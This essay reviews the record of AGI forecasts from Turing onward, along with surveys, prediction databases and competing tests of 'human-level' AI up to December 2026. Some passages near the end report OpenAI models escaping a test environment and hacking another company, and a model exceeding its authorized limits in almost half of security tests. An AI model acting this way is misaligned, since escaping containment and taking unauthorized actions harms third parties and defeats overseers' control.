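Alan Turing's forecast was more exact than most later ones. In 1950 he described a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. He expected that in about fifty years a computer would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. No program managed this by 2000. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran five-minute games of this kind for *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). When they told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a persona, interrogators took it for the human in 73% of games and were right in the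 other 27%.

Turing's forecast therefore came true about 25 years late, although he had set a low bar. In the same experiment, interrogators took ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, for the human 23% of the time, close to the 30% in Turing's forecast. In a 1952 radio discussion, he said it would be at least 100 years before a machine stood any chance in a harder version of the game, with no questions barred.

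Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, said in 1957 that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997, forty years after the forecast. His most famous forecast is that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually cite it from his 1965 book, but Muehlhauser (2016), who traced early predictions to their original texts, dates it to 1960. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was predicting human-level AI.

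The context qualifies Simon's forecast about jobs more than his forecast about machines. Comparative advantage depends on relative cost, so people can keep doing work that machines can also do. But Simon still expected machines to be technically capable of all human work by about 1980, and they were not.

Marvin Minsky of MIT is famous for a forecast he may never have made. In a 1970 article in *Life* magazine, the journalist Brad Darrach quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied the quotation when he saw it in print and later called it made up. Darrach was a careless reporter. He called Turing "Ronald", misspelled the name of the robot he was describing, and claimed it could explore the moon for months, though it could barely travel down a straight corridor. Minsky later said he had believed that AI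 might take four to four hundred years, but Muehlhauser found no record of him endorsing that view before 1981.

A passage Minsky wrote himself in 1967 is a fairer test of his forecasting. He was convinced that people would have "substantially solved" the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. If a generation is thirty years, that forecast failed in 1997.

For fifteen years, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg has predicted almost the same date for AGI. At the end of 2011, his forecast for human-level AGI was a log-normal distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail of later dates. The most likely year was 2025 and the mean was 2028, which puts the median at about 2027. He now forecasts "minimal AGI", which The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* describes as an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people can typically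 do. Under Legg's proposed test, the system must pass a broad set of such tasks, and teams of people with full access to it must then fail to find a weak point after months of searching.

In September 2026 Legg was still "comfortable" with a 50% chance by 2028 and thought it was too early to say anyone had achieved AGI, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. In November, after AI produced a series of mathematical results, he raised the figure to 65%.

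Legg's fellow co-founder Demis Hassabis has moved closer to Legg's forecast. Hassabis put AGI five to ten years away in January 2026 and two to three years away by October (Tom's Guide, *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, 2026). He defines AGI more strictly than Legg does, as a system with all human cognitive abilities, including the ability to invent something like general relativity. Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, agrees with the January estimate and predicts no AGI this decade.

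### What surveys found

Surveys, unlike famous forecasts, include researchers who would never have published a date. In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked computer scientists working in or near AI when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. Of the respondents, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50, according to the results he published in 1973. The 50 years ended in 2022, so only those who said more than 50 can still be right.

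The scientists Michie surveyed were much more cautious than Simon or Minsky. The research group AI Impacts, in *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, counts 63 respondents, while Muehlhauser gives 67. The respondents' median forecast of about fifty years is the third longest of the eleven surveys that AI Impacts compared, although Michie offered no option between 20 and 50 years.

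Muehlhauser knew of no other survey until 2005. Müller and Bostrom ran a survey in 2012 and 2013, which they describe in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025). Their median respondent saw a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075.

The largest survey of AI researchers took place in October 2023. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report answers from 2,778 people who had published at six leading conferences and journals. They asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast gave an even chance by 2047. They asked others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and that forecast gave an even chance by 2116.

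An occupation is made up of tasks, so the automation of all tasks and of all occupations should arrive at nearly the same time. Grace and colleagues do not know why the forecasts are 69 years apart. Before answering about all occupations, respondents had to consider particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and name a job they expected to be among the last automated. That may have made full automation seem more distant. Only the question about tasks told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

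A smaller change of wording also affected the forecasts. Grace and colleagues asked half the respondents to name the years by which machines would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being able to do every task. They asked the other half how likely this was within certain numbers of years. People who named years put a 50% chance 17 years away, while people who gave probabilities put it 34 years away.

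The 2047 date is calculated from the responses and may not be a year that anyone named. Each person gave three pairs of years and probabilities, and the researchers fitted a curve to each set and averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgement calls. Changes between rounds are probably more informative than the date, because the method stayed much the same. The estimate for all tasks moved only from 2061 to 2060 between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, over the next year, which included the launch of ChatGPT.

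Grace and colleagues also asked about an intelligence explosion, and the median respondent thought the argument for one had about an even chance of being broadly correct. But the median estimate was only a 10% chance that AI would become vastly better than people at all professions within two years of matching them, and a 60% chance within thirty years. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, but as of October 2025 its *FAQ* still listed the results as coming soon.

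*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives newer figures, from April and May, for a panel that the institute surveys regularly. The panel includes AI experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments). The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

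News reports can easily omit that assumption. Multiplying an 80% chance of agreement this century by a 50% chance that it comes by 2050, if it comes at all, gives a 40% chance by 2050. The experts expected the conditional chance to reach 75% by 2065, so by rough interpolation the unconditional chance reaches 50% in about 2057. This is thirty years later than Legg's date, and although his bar is lower, the difference is probably not enough to explain the gap.

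### The database of AI predictions

Critics of AI forecasting often joke that human-level AI is always about twenty years away. They also joke that experts expect the technology just in time to save them from their own deaths, a pattern that *Wired*'s Kevin Kelly named the Maes–Garreau law in 2007. Armstrong and Sotala tested both claims with a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each dated prediction to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range.

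Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert, 21 were for 16 to 25 years ahead, which gives some support to the joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away. The evidence does not support the joke that forecasters expect it near the end of their own lives. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 22% of these named a year within five years of the expected death. About 17% would have done so if the dates had been spread evenly across the thirty years on either side of it. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned version of the database, shows almost no correlation (−0.017) between forecasters' ages and how far ahead they looked. If people predicted AI for the end of their own lives, the young would look much further ahead than the old.

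Another of the paper's findings, that experts' dates look just like those of non-experts, has often been repeated, but it came from a spreadsheet mistake. AI Impacts noticed that the public data had no column showing who was an expert. One column recorded how each person had reached the prediction, and "expert authority" was one possible entry. That label appeared on 62 predictions, the same as the number of supposed experts, and the other 33 matched the number of supposed non-experts. Sotala agreed that the label had probably been mistaken for a record of who was an expert.

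The label roughly meant that a prediction relied on an expert's intuition without further reasons. An AI researcher who gave an argument could therefore count as a non-expert, while Darrach, the *Life* journalist, counted as an expert because he had quoted some. Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and I. J. Good each appeared in both groups. Armstrong then recounted the predictions by the forecasters' actual occupations:

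| Group | Dates 10–25 years ahead | Dates more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

AGI researchers tend to predict earlier dates than other AI researchers, though there are few predictions from each group. In the cleaned dataset of 65 predictions, the median date among those made since 2000 is 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for the others. This difference does not show which group is right. People who believe that general AI is near have more reason to work on it, so their optimism may be why they entered the field rather than something they learned there.

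Collections of public predictions also leave out most researchers. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the predictions in the cleaned set came from a few early AI scientists, a close group of futurists from the 1990s, and one series of interviews. People with exciting views are more likely to announce them, and AI Impacts found that survey answers from similar people put the date roughly a decade later than public statements did.

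Armstrong and Sotala also compared the 15 predictions that had already failed with the whole set. The two groups looked alike, which suggested that newer forecasters were repeating old mistakes. AI Impacts objected that only forecasts of near dates had had time to fail. For example, a forecast from 1990 could have failed by 2012 only if it gave a date within 22 years. AI Impacts' more direct comparison found that forecasts from before and after 2000 gave dates about equally far ahead. But all six from before 1980 gave dates less than 30 years ahead, the overall median, so the earliest forecasters seem to have been unusually optimistic.

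A forecast that keeps putting human-level AI twenty years away is not necessarily a mistake. If a forecaster gives it a 3% chance of arriving in any given year, it has even odds of arriving within about 23 years. If it still hasn't arrived a decade later, the same yearly chance again gives even odds within about 23 years. The forecaster would be wrong only if they ignored evidence that the yearly chance had changed.

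### Kurzweil's marks

Kurzweil is unusual in having made enough dated predictions to score. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he described the years 2009 and 2019 in detail. He later graded 147 of his predictions for 2009 and counted 115 as entirely correct and 12 as essentially correct, or 86% in total.

Independent assessors gave lower ratings. Armstrong divided the chapter on 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to judge them. The volunteers rated a little over 40% as true or weakly true. When volunteers did the same for the 2019 predictions, they judged more than half of the statements plainly false.

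Both sides had room for interpretation. For example, Kurzweil expected people to create most text in 2009 by speaking to a computer. Speech recognition worked fairly well by then, but people still typed. A grader could give him some credit for getting the direction right, or none because it didn't happen. The audits are more useful because the graders had no stake in the result and read each statement as a claim about a particular year. They give little reason to trust Kurzweil's exact dates, though most of the predictions were about consumer technology, not human-level AI.

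Kurzweil's prediction that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029 is still unresolved, and he has a $20,000 bet on it with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. Their rules call for two-hour interviews, so Jones and Bergen's five-minute games do not settle the bet.

### Forecasts over shorter periods

Forecasters have done better when predicting test scores one year ahead. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews a survey whose median forecast for 2025 was close to the result on most benchmarks related to AI research. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* adds that the same group underestimated AI companies' revenue and overestimated how much the public would care about AI. The group was unusual in that its median date for AI better than people at every cognitive task was 2030. Its accuracy on one year of benchmarks makes its longer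 forecasts somewhat more credible, but does not test its view of which benchmark scores amount to human-level AI.

Individuals still made bad predictions over the same period. *2025 in AI predictions* includes a forecast that a model would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, by the end of the year, but the best score was 37.2%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's broader panel has recently underestimated how fast AI would improve. In spring 2026 its median expert expected the best time horizon at an 80% success rate to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still running, METR reported a model with a horizon of 3.1 hours. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes an earlier round, in which experts forecast a coding benchmark score for the end of 2030. AI systems matched that score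 soon after the survey closed.

The panel also considered the Millennium Prize problems, seven mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts gave a 60% chance that AI would help to solve one by 2040. They gave a 20% chance for 2030, according to AIgazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*. The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven, so AI helped to solve one in 2026.

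A common way to grade such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. The experts' 20% for 2030 scores (1 − 0.2)^2 = 0.64, which is poor, while their 60% for 2040 scores 0.16. One event cannot show that a panel is badly calibrated, because events with a 20% chance should happen one time in five. But the misses on time horizons, coding and mathematics were all in the same direction.

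### Major forecasts as of December 2026

| Forecaster | Forecast | Criterion | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | Computer plays the imitation game well by about 2000 | Interrogators right at most 70% of the time after five minutes | Failed; happened about 25 years late |
| Simon, 1957 | Computer is world chess champion by 1967 | Beats the human champion in a match | Failed; happened in 1997 |
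| Von Foerster and colleagues, 1960 | Population goes to infinity around November 2026 | Population stays near the curve | Failed |
| Simon, 1960 | Machines able to do any human work by 1980 | Technical ability in every job | Failed |
| Good, 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine by 2000 | Surpasses everyone at all intellectual work | Failed |
| Minsky, 1967 | AI "substantially solved" within a generation | Human-level AI by 1997 | Failed |
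| Minsky, 1970 | Average human intelligence by 1973–1978 | None, as he denied saying it | Not scored |
| Moravec, 1988 | Human equivalence in a supercomputer by 2010 | 10^13 operations a second, and human ability | Met for hardware, failed for ability |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence in 2005–2030 | Surpasses people generally | Open |
| Yudkowsky, 1996 | Singularity by 2021 | Runaway growth in machine intelligence | Failed |
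| Bostrom, 1998 | Computers reach his upper estimate for the brain in 2015–2024 | 10^17 operations a second | Met in 2018 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | Computer passes the Turing test by 2029 | Rules of his bet with Kapor | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Singularity in 2045 | Machines with a billion times humanity's computing power | Open |
| Legg, 2011 | Even chance of human-level AGI by about 2028 | His test for minimal AGI | Open |
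| Altman, 2025 | AI produces new scientific insights by 2026 | A result that people did not already have | Met |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | Superintelligence by the end of 2027 | Far better than the best people at nearly everything | Open |
| Hassabis, 2026 | AGI in 2028 or 2029 | All human cognitive abilities | Open |
| Marcus, 2026 | No AGI this decade | The same as for Hassabis | Open |

Forecasts about hardware and single tasks could succeed even if the forecaster was wrong about everything else. But until someone builds human-level AI, every forecast of its arrival has either failed or is still open, so optimists can't have any successes. Sceptics who say "not by this year" are always right until it arrives, when all their remaining forecasts fail together. These failures show that the early optimists were wrong, but they are much weaker evidence about people who now say 2028.

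### Why the record is hard to score

Many forecasters never defined what they were predicting. Minsky did not say what would count as a substantial solution, and even careful surveys can be ambiguous. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 article defines AGI by comparison with a 90th-percentile professional, but one of its footnotes refers to "top human performance". Small differences in wording also matter once a forecast's date is close. Reports give Legg's forecast both as "by 2028" and as "before 2028". The forecast has 25 months left if it includes the whole of 2028, and 13 months if it does not.

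People also remember the most embarrassing forecasts. Writers repeat Minsky's disputed quotation far more often than the cautious forecasts of Michie's respondents or the mathematician Claude Shannon. In 1963 Shannon correctly expected no spectacular results from artificial neural networks within a decade or two. The same bias leads people to forget sceptics' mistakes. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut said it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at Go, but AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players 19 years later.

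Some readers score probabilistic forecasts as if they were firm predictions. In December 2011, Shane Legg published a log-normal distribution for the arrival of human-level AI that implies only about a 2% chance by the end of 2018. Boys Who Cried AI, a site that tracks AGI predictions, lists his forecast as incorrect on its page *Shane Legg* because 2018 passed without human-level AI. If anything, that outcome counts slightly in his favour.

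Readers can also mistake a predicted share of a panel for a probability. AIgazine reported that experts gave 23% odds to rapid AI progress by 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute had asked panellists what share of the panel would, looking back, choose the rapid scenario as the closest match. Someone who was sure that progress would be moderate could still expect 23% of colleagues to choose the rapid scenario. Readers pointed out that the institute's own report had presented these shares as probabilities, and a comment on its *Introducing LEAP* thanks the institute for correcting the error.

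Some forecasts are also meant to influence people. Tom's Guide notes that Hassabis has acknowledged using some urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously. That makes it harder to know whether a statement is his best estimate or a warning, though it does not make his date insincere.

### Claims that the singularity has begun

In July 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast, "We're now, like, in the singularity". ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) reports that he spoke days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company. According to The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*, he described AI as moving along an exponential curve with no single tipping point, and he had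 already written in June 2025 that "the takeoff has started".

Elon Musk went further on 22 November, two days after Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, writing that superintelligence had undeniably arrived and welcoming readers to the singularity. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) reports AI researcher Yann LeCun's reply that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, while most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. This is evidence against superintelligence, if the word means being far better than the best people in practically every field, but weaker evidence against a singularity, since AI could transform research quickly without being able to drive.

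According to Vesti.bg, evidence for a singularity in the classical sense would have to show AI doing most of the research cycle with less and less human help, gains carrying over to other fields, and each generation helping to build a much stronger successor in less time. The twofold speed-up that METR found at Anthropic fits part of this description, but people still led the research there, and one doubling does not show that the next will come sooner. Vesti.bg adds that Altman runs a company that sells the systems he is judging, which raises the standard of proof for his claims but does not make him wrong.

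If a singularity is the point after which earlier models of the future stop working, people can also look for it in the forecasting record. The median forecasts for 2025 were about right on benchmarks, so ordinary forecasting methods still worked in the year Altman wrote that essay. By May 2026, AI systems had nearly reached the expert panel's year-end forecast for time horizons, and the speed-up that METR reported in November surprised even the AI Futures Project. Those are large misses, but forecasters could still explain them as faster progress on trends they were already tracking.

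## What "human-level" measures

People can disagree about whether the same machine fulfills a forecast of human-level AI. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might one day look back on it as the model that brought AGI. The nonprofit ARC Prize, whose reasoning test the model had almost completed, saw meaningful progress but did not claim the model was AGI, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

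Any test of "human-level" AI has to compare the machine with some group of people. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that people differ too much in education, culture and access to tools to provide a fixed reference point, and that "human-level" is therefore a sociological comparison rather than a definition. A tester can still choose a comparison group, but the best-known tests use different groups, tasks and ways of combining the results.

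### Five tests

In 2005 the AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed an "employment test", which a machine passes if it can do the jobs that people ordinarily do for pay. The share of jobs it can do acceptably measures its progress. OpenAI's charter similarly defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (Subasioglu and Subasioglu, 2025) mentions a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft that reportedly defined AGI by profits instead.

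Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, objected that laws or customs might keep a machine from doing a job it is able to do. Their scheme, from Google DeepMind, grades what a system can do, whether or not anyone uses it. An "Emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better, a "Competent" one matches the median skilled adult, and higher levels require performance at the 90th percentile, at the 99th, and above all humans. Systems are always compared with people who have the skill, so only fluent, literate English speakers count for a task in written English. A general system earns a level by reaching it on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues thought "Competent AGI" best fitted many earlier definitions. They rated the language models of 2023 as Emerging, and *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*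 (2025) gives the same rating to systems of about 2024.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, compared machines with a well-educated adult. They took ten broad abilities from the leading psychological theory of human intelligence, which rests on a century of test results, and made each worth 10% of the total score. By their definition, a machine that scores 100% is an AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

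DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg defines "minimal AGI" as a system that matches a typical person and shows no weak points after a months-long search for them. His co-founder Demis Hassabis requires a system to have every human cognitive ability. He has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and checking whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915.

### Five verdicts on one model

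GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, does not get the same result on all five tests:

| Test | Compared with | To pass | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment test | Paid workers | Do the jobs people do | Fails, with partial credit |
| "Competent AGI" | Median skilled adult | Match them on most cognitive tasks | Probably passes |
| AGI score | Well-educated adult | Score 100% across ten abilities | Probably fails |
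| Minimal AGI | Typical person | Have no weak point that testers can find | Fails |
| Hassabis's standard | All people, including Einstein | Have every human cognitive ability | Fails; cannot take the 1911 test |

The employment test includes cooks, nurses and builders, whose physical work a language model cannot do. Even in office work, the model's record is mixed. On a test of financial and policy questions based on real spreadsheets and reports, it answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). An employer might find the model very useful but would still supervise its work.

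"Competent AGI" is easier to reach because a system needs to match the median skilled adult on only most cognitive tasks and can fail badly on the rest. GPT-6.2 Astra probably qualifies, given its strength in mathematics, programming, law and science. Nobody can confirm this, however, because a firm rating would need a standard set of tasks, as Morris and colleagues acknowledged.

Hendrycks and colleagues allow no such gaps. They gave GPT-5 full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. If GPT-6.2 Astra still can't do that, it can score at most 90%, however good it is at everything else. The model also makes mistakes on simple visual questions, which lower its score and are what Legg's testers would look for. Their search for failures is a hard test even for strong systems. In 2023 an amateur repeatedly beat one of the best Go programs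 by exploiting a blind spot that researchers had found with another program.

The 1911 test can't be used on GPT-6.2 Astra, because the model's training data covers general relativity. Somebody would have to train a new system on texts from before 1911. The test does address a real problem. Subasioglu and Subasioglu point out that a high score may show only that the training data contained similar material. But a failure would also be hard to interpret, because far less text survives from before 1911 than developers now train on, and because almost no physicist alive in 1911 could have passed.

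### How to add up uneven abilities

Critics of the AGI score focus on how it combines the ten abilities. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, notes that equal weights deduct only ten points from a system that can't retain anything new between sessions, and asks whether such a system is generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that general intelligence means being good enough in every area and recalculates the scores with averages that penalize weak areas more.

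The overall score depends heavily on the choice of average. GPT-5's ten marks, each out of ten, are 9, 10, 10, 7, 4, 0, 4, 4, 6 and 3. The ordinary average is 57%. The geometric mean, which multiplies the marks and takes the tenth root, is zero because the memory mark is zero. If that mark rose to 1, the ordinary average would rise to 58% and the geometric mean to 49%. Neither average is a natural measure of the distance to human level.

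In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja, who helped devise the score, and Hiscott (2025) took 57% to mean that AI was already halfway to AGI and that the remaining work was mostly ordinary research and engineering. A straight line through the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5 would reach 100% around the start of 2029. But memory storage stayed at zero while other abilities improved, so the line can't be used to predict when memory storage will improve.

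*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) explains that if AGI means doing every task at the level of a human expert, the definition remains coherent when progress is uneven, but the progress becomes hard to interpret. A system that beats people in 80% of fields could be close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what the other 20% requires.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) rates the definition highly for fixing its ten abilities in advance, since nobody can then drop an inconvenient ability after seeing a model's results. It also notes that the definition omits autonomous action and does not settle whether good performance on request is enough. For example, a machine could answer every question but still need a person to decide which questions to ask.

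Legg and other researchers at DeepMind have since moved away from a single number. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a profile of ten mental faculties. For each faculty, the profile would give the percentage of people the system outperforms, in a sample representing adults with at least a secondary education. A reader could see, for example, that a system was better than 99% of people at reasoning and 20% at social understanding, and decide which of those mattered for their purpose.

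### Easy questions and hard theorems

Current models' abilities are very uneven. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, but 41.4% on a test of routine business tasks that involve several programs, according to Live Science. Four days after the announcement that Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, Google researchers published a test that asks, for example, how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Several leading models got some of the questions wrong.

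*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 such questions, grouped into families of one original and three close variations. The five best of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and variations, the same five averaged 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra did best with 92.4% (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Some smaller models fell below 20% on consistency, though they could solve nearly every family when given several tries.

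Part of this drop is expected, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. People also make slips, so models should be compared with people who answer the same questions repeatedly. Kelly and colleagues also kept an original question only if at least one model in a trial group had failed it, so models would do better on easy questions picked at random. Even so, an error rate of a few percent is a serious obstacle to giving models work with hundreds of steps that nobody checks.

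Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) instead attributes uneven ability to a lack of general skills such as monitoring one's own thinking, which lets a student who gets a bad mark notice the weakness and work harder on it. The exam results suggest that on the simplest questions, the more common problem is that models misread the picture.

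The worst part for a user may be that the errors are hard to predict. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) points out that a small change in wording can turn a right answer into a wrong one, so a model that is very good on average can still be difficult to use. It cites an experiment in which AI improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. A human colleague's skill at one task is a fairly good guide to their skill at the next, and the label "human-level" can lead people to assume the same of a machine.

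Weak points can also disappear quickly. Kelly (2026) reports in *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* that the leading models made significant progress on the questions within six months.

### The model and its setup

A model's score also depends on the software around it. ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's newest test, puts a model into simple games without instructions, and it has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all of the games. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. An adapted setup for OpenAI's models also preserves their reasoning from one step to the next and condenses long histories, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains. The difference is large:

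| Model | Standard setup | With preserved reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol come from The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, and OpenAI ran the higher-scoring test itself. In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) also stresses that GPT-6.2 Astra needed the special setup for its perfect score.

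François Chollet, who created the test, considers general-purpose settings fair if every customer can use them and nobody designed them for the test. He rules out software that contains knowledge of the test. The standard setup is probably better for comparing different companies' models. But the adapted setup seems fairer for comparing models with people, because people remember what they were thinking a moment ago.

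Burnell and colleagues also favour testing the whole system, including its tools. They admit the awkward result that a model becomes "more intelligent" when given better software, which is like saying a person becomes more intelligent by picking up a calculator. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan give an extreme case in AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, where a language model that plays mediocre chess will beat anyone if it can download a chess engine.

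ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human participant on 96% of the levels in ARC Prize's test. This is good evidence that the model learns efficiently in small, rule-bound games, but ARC Prize said when it launched the test that even a perfect score would not prove AGI. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) adds that the scores don't establish whether the model meets OpenAI's definition, which is about paid work.

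### How long machines take to cross the human range

Even in a single skill, human level is a wide range. In *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (Grace, 2015), Katja Grace asked how long AI would take to get from the ability of an ordinary person to that of Einstein. She looked at how long machines had taken to cross the human range in the past. She did not think the common argument for a short gap worked in any straightforward way. That argument is that the two people's brains are almost the same size, so a small improvement in the machine should be enough.

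AI Impacts, the group she helped to found, later estimated how long software took to cross the range of human ability in several tasks. Chess programs took roughly half a century to go from the level of a human beginner to clearly better than any person. Go programs took at least thirty years. Software for sorting photographs into categories took about three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one.

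While a machine is slowly moving through the range of human ability, it is better than some people and worse than others, so a forecast of the year of "human-level" chess could be off by decades depending on which people the forecaster meant. This slow progress is also evidence against the idea that a machine must far surpass people as soon as it matches them. But it is weaker evidence about an intelligence explosion, because a chess program does not design its successor.

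AI has crossed the human range much faster in recent cases. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated the mathematical abilities of the best language models as only Emerging, and three years later a language model proved the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematics may be a favourable case because a computer can check the answers, but it still shows that chess and Go are a poor guide to how long AI will take to cross the human range in other skills.

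The range that counts as human-level is wider still for general ability, because machines reach and pass human performance at different times for different skills. A machine beat the best human chess player in 1997, but machines still could not count coffee mugs reliably in 2026. By the time a machine catches up in its last weak skill, it will be far ahead in most of the others, so there may never be a machine that is level with people in all skills at once.

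### Whether AGI is a milestone

Kapoor and Narayanan go further and argue that reaching AGI, by whatever definition, would not be an important event in itself. They contrast it with the Manhattan Project. An atomic explosion is unmistakable, and the bomb immediately affected the war and the world order. If a machine crossed some threshold of general ability, nobody would be sure it had happened, and the economy would be the same the next day.

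Their main reason is that technology affects the economy only when people use it. They expect AI to take decades to spread, as electricity, computers and the internet did. Those technologies spread slowly because companies had to develop products, train workers and reorganize, and governments had to write new rules. Narayanan has also argued that the outside world limits how fast AI can develop, a point Ajeya Cotra raised with him in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*. An agent that books travel or drives a car learns from failures in real conditions, so its developers have to wait for those failures, and the public may not want to be test subjects.

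Kapoor and Narayanan argue that each kind of AGI definition has a flaw. Definitions based on economic effects describe the world rather than the machine. For example, whether AI can replace a medical researcher depends partly on whether people let it run large experiments on patients. Definitions based on humanlike thinking require knowledge of a system's inner workings that researchers do not have. Definitions based on test scores encourage companies to build systems that do well on the tests. They conclude that people can recognize AGI only after its effects have appeared, and that a company's announcement of AGI gives businesses and governments no reason to act differently.

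They answer fears of a catastrophe by separating capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which depends on what people let it do. They expect businesses and regulators to keep systems under supervision. Events have since made this separation look less secure. OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and hacked another company, although nobody had given them the power to do so. Live Science reports that GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authorized limits in almost half of cases in one set of security tests. GPT-6 Astra stayed within them every time, so better design may fix the problem. Still, a sufficiently capable system can sometimes obtain power that its owners meant to withhold.

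A second reply is that the point at which AI can do AI research is an important threshold, whatever people call it. The argument from slow adoption is weakest here because the company that builds the system is also its first user. It does not have to find customers, retrain an industry or wait for a change in the law, and most failed experiments harm nobody. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, while its researchers still used the models as assistants. Large effects on research therefore seem possible well before a machine passes Legg's test or Hassabis's.

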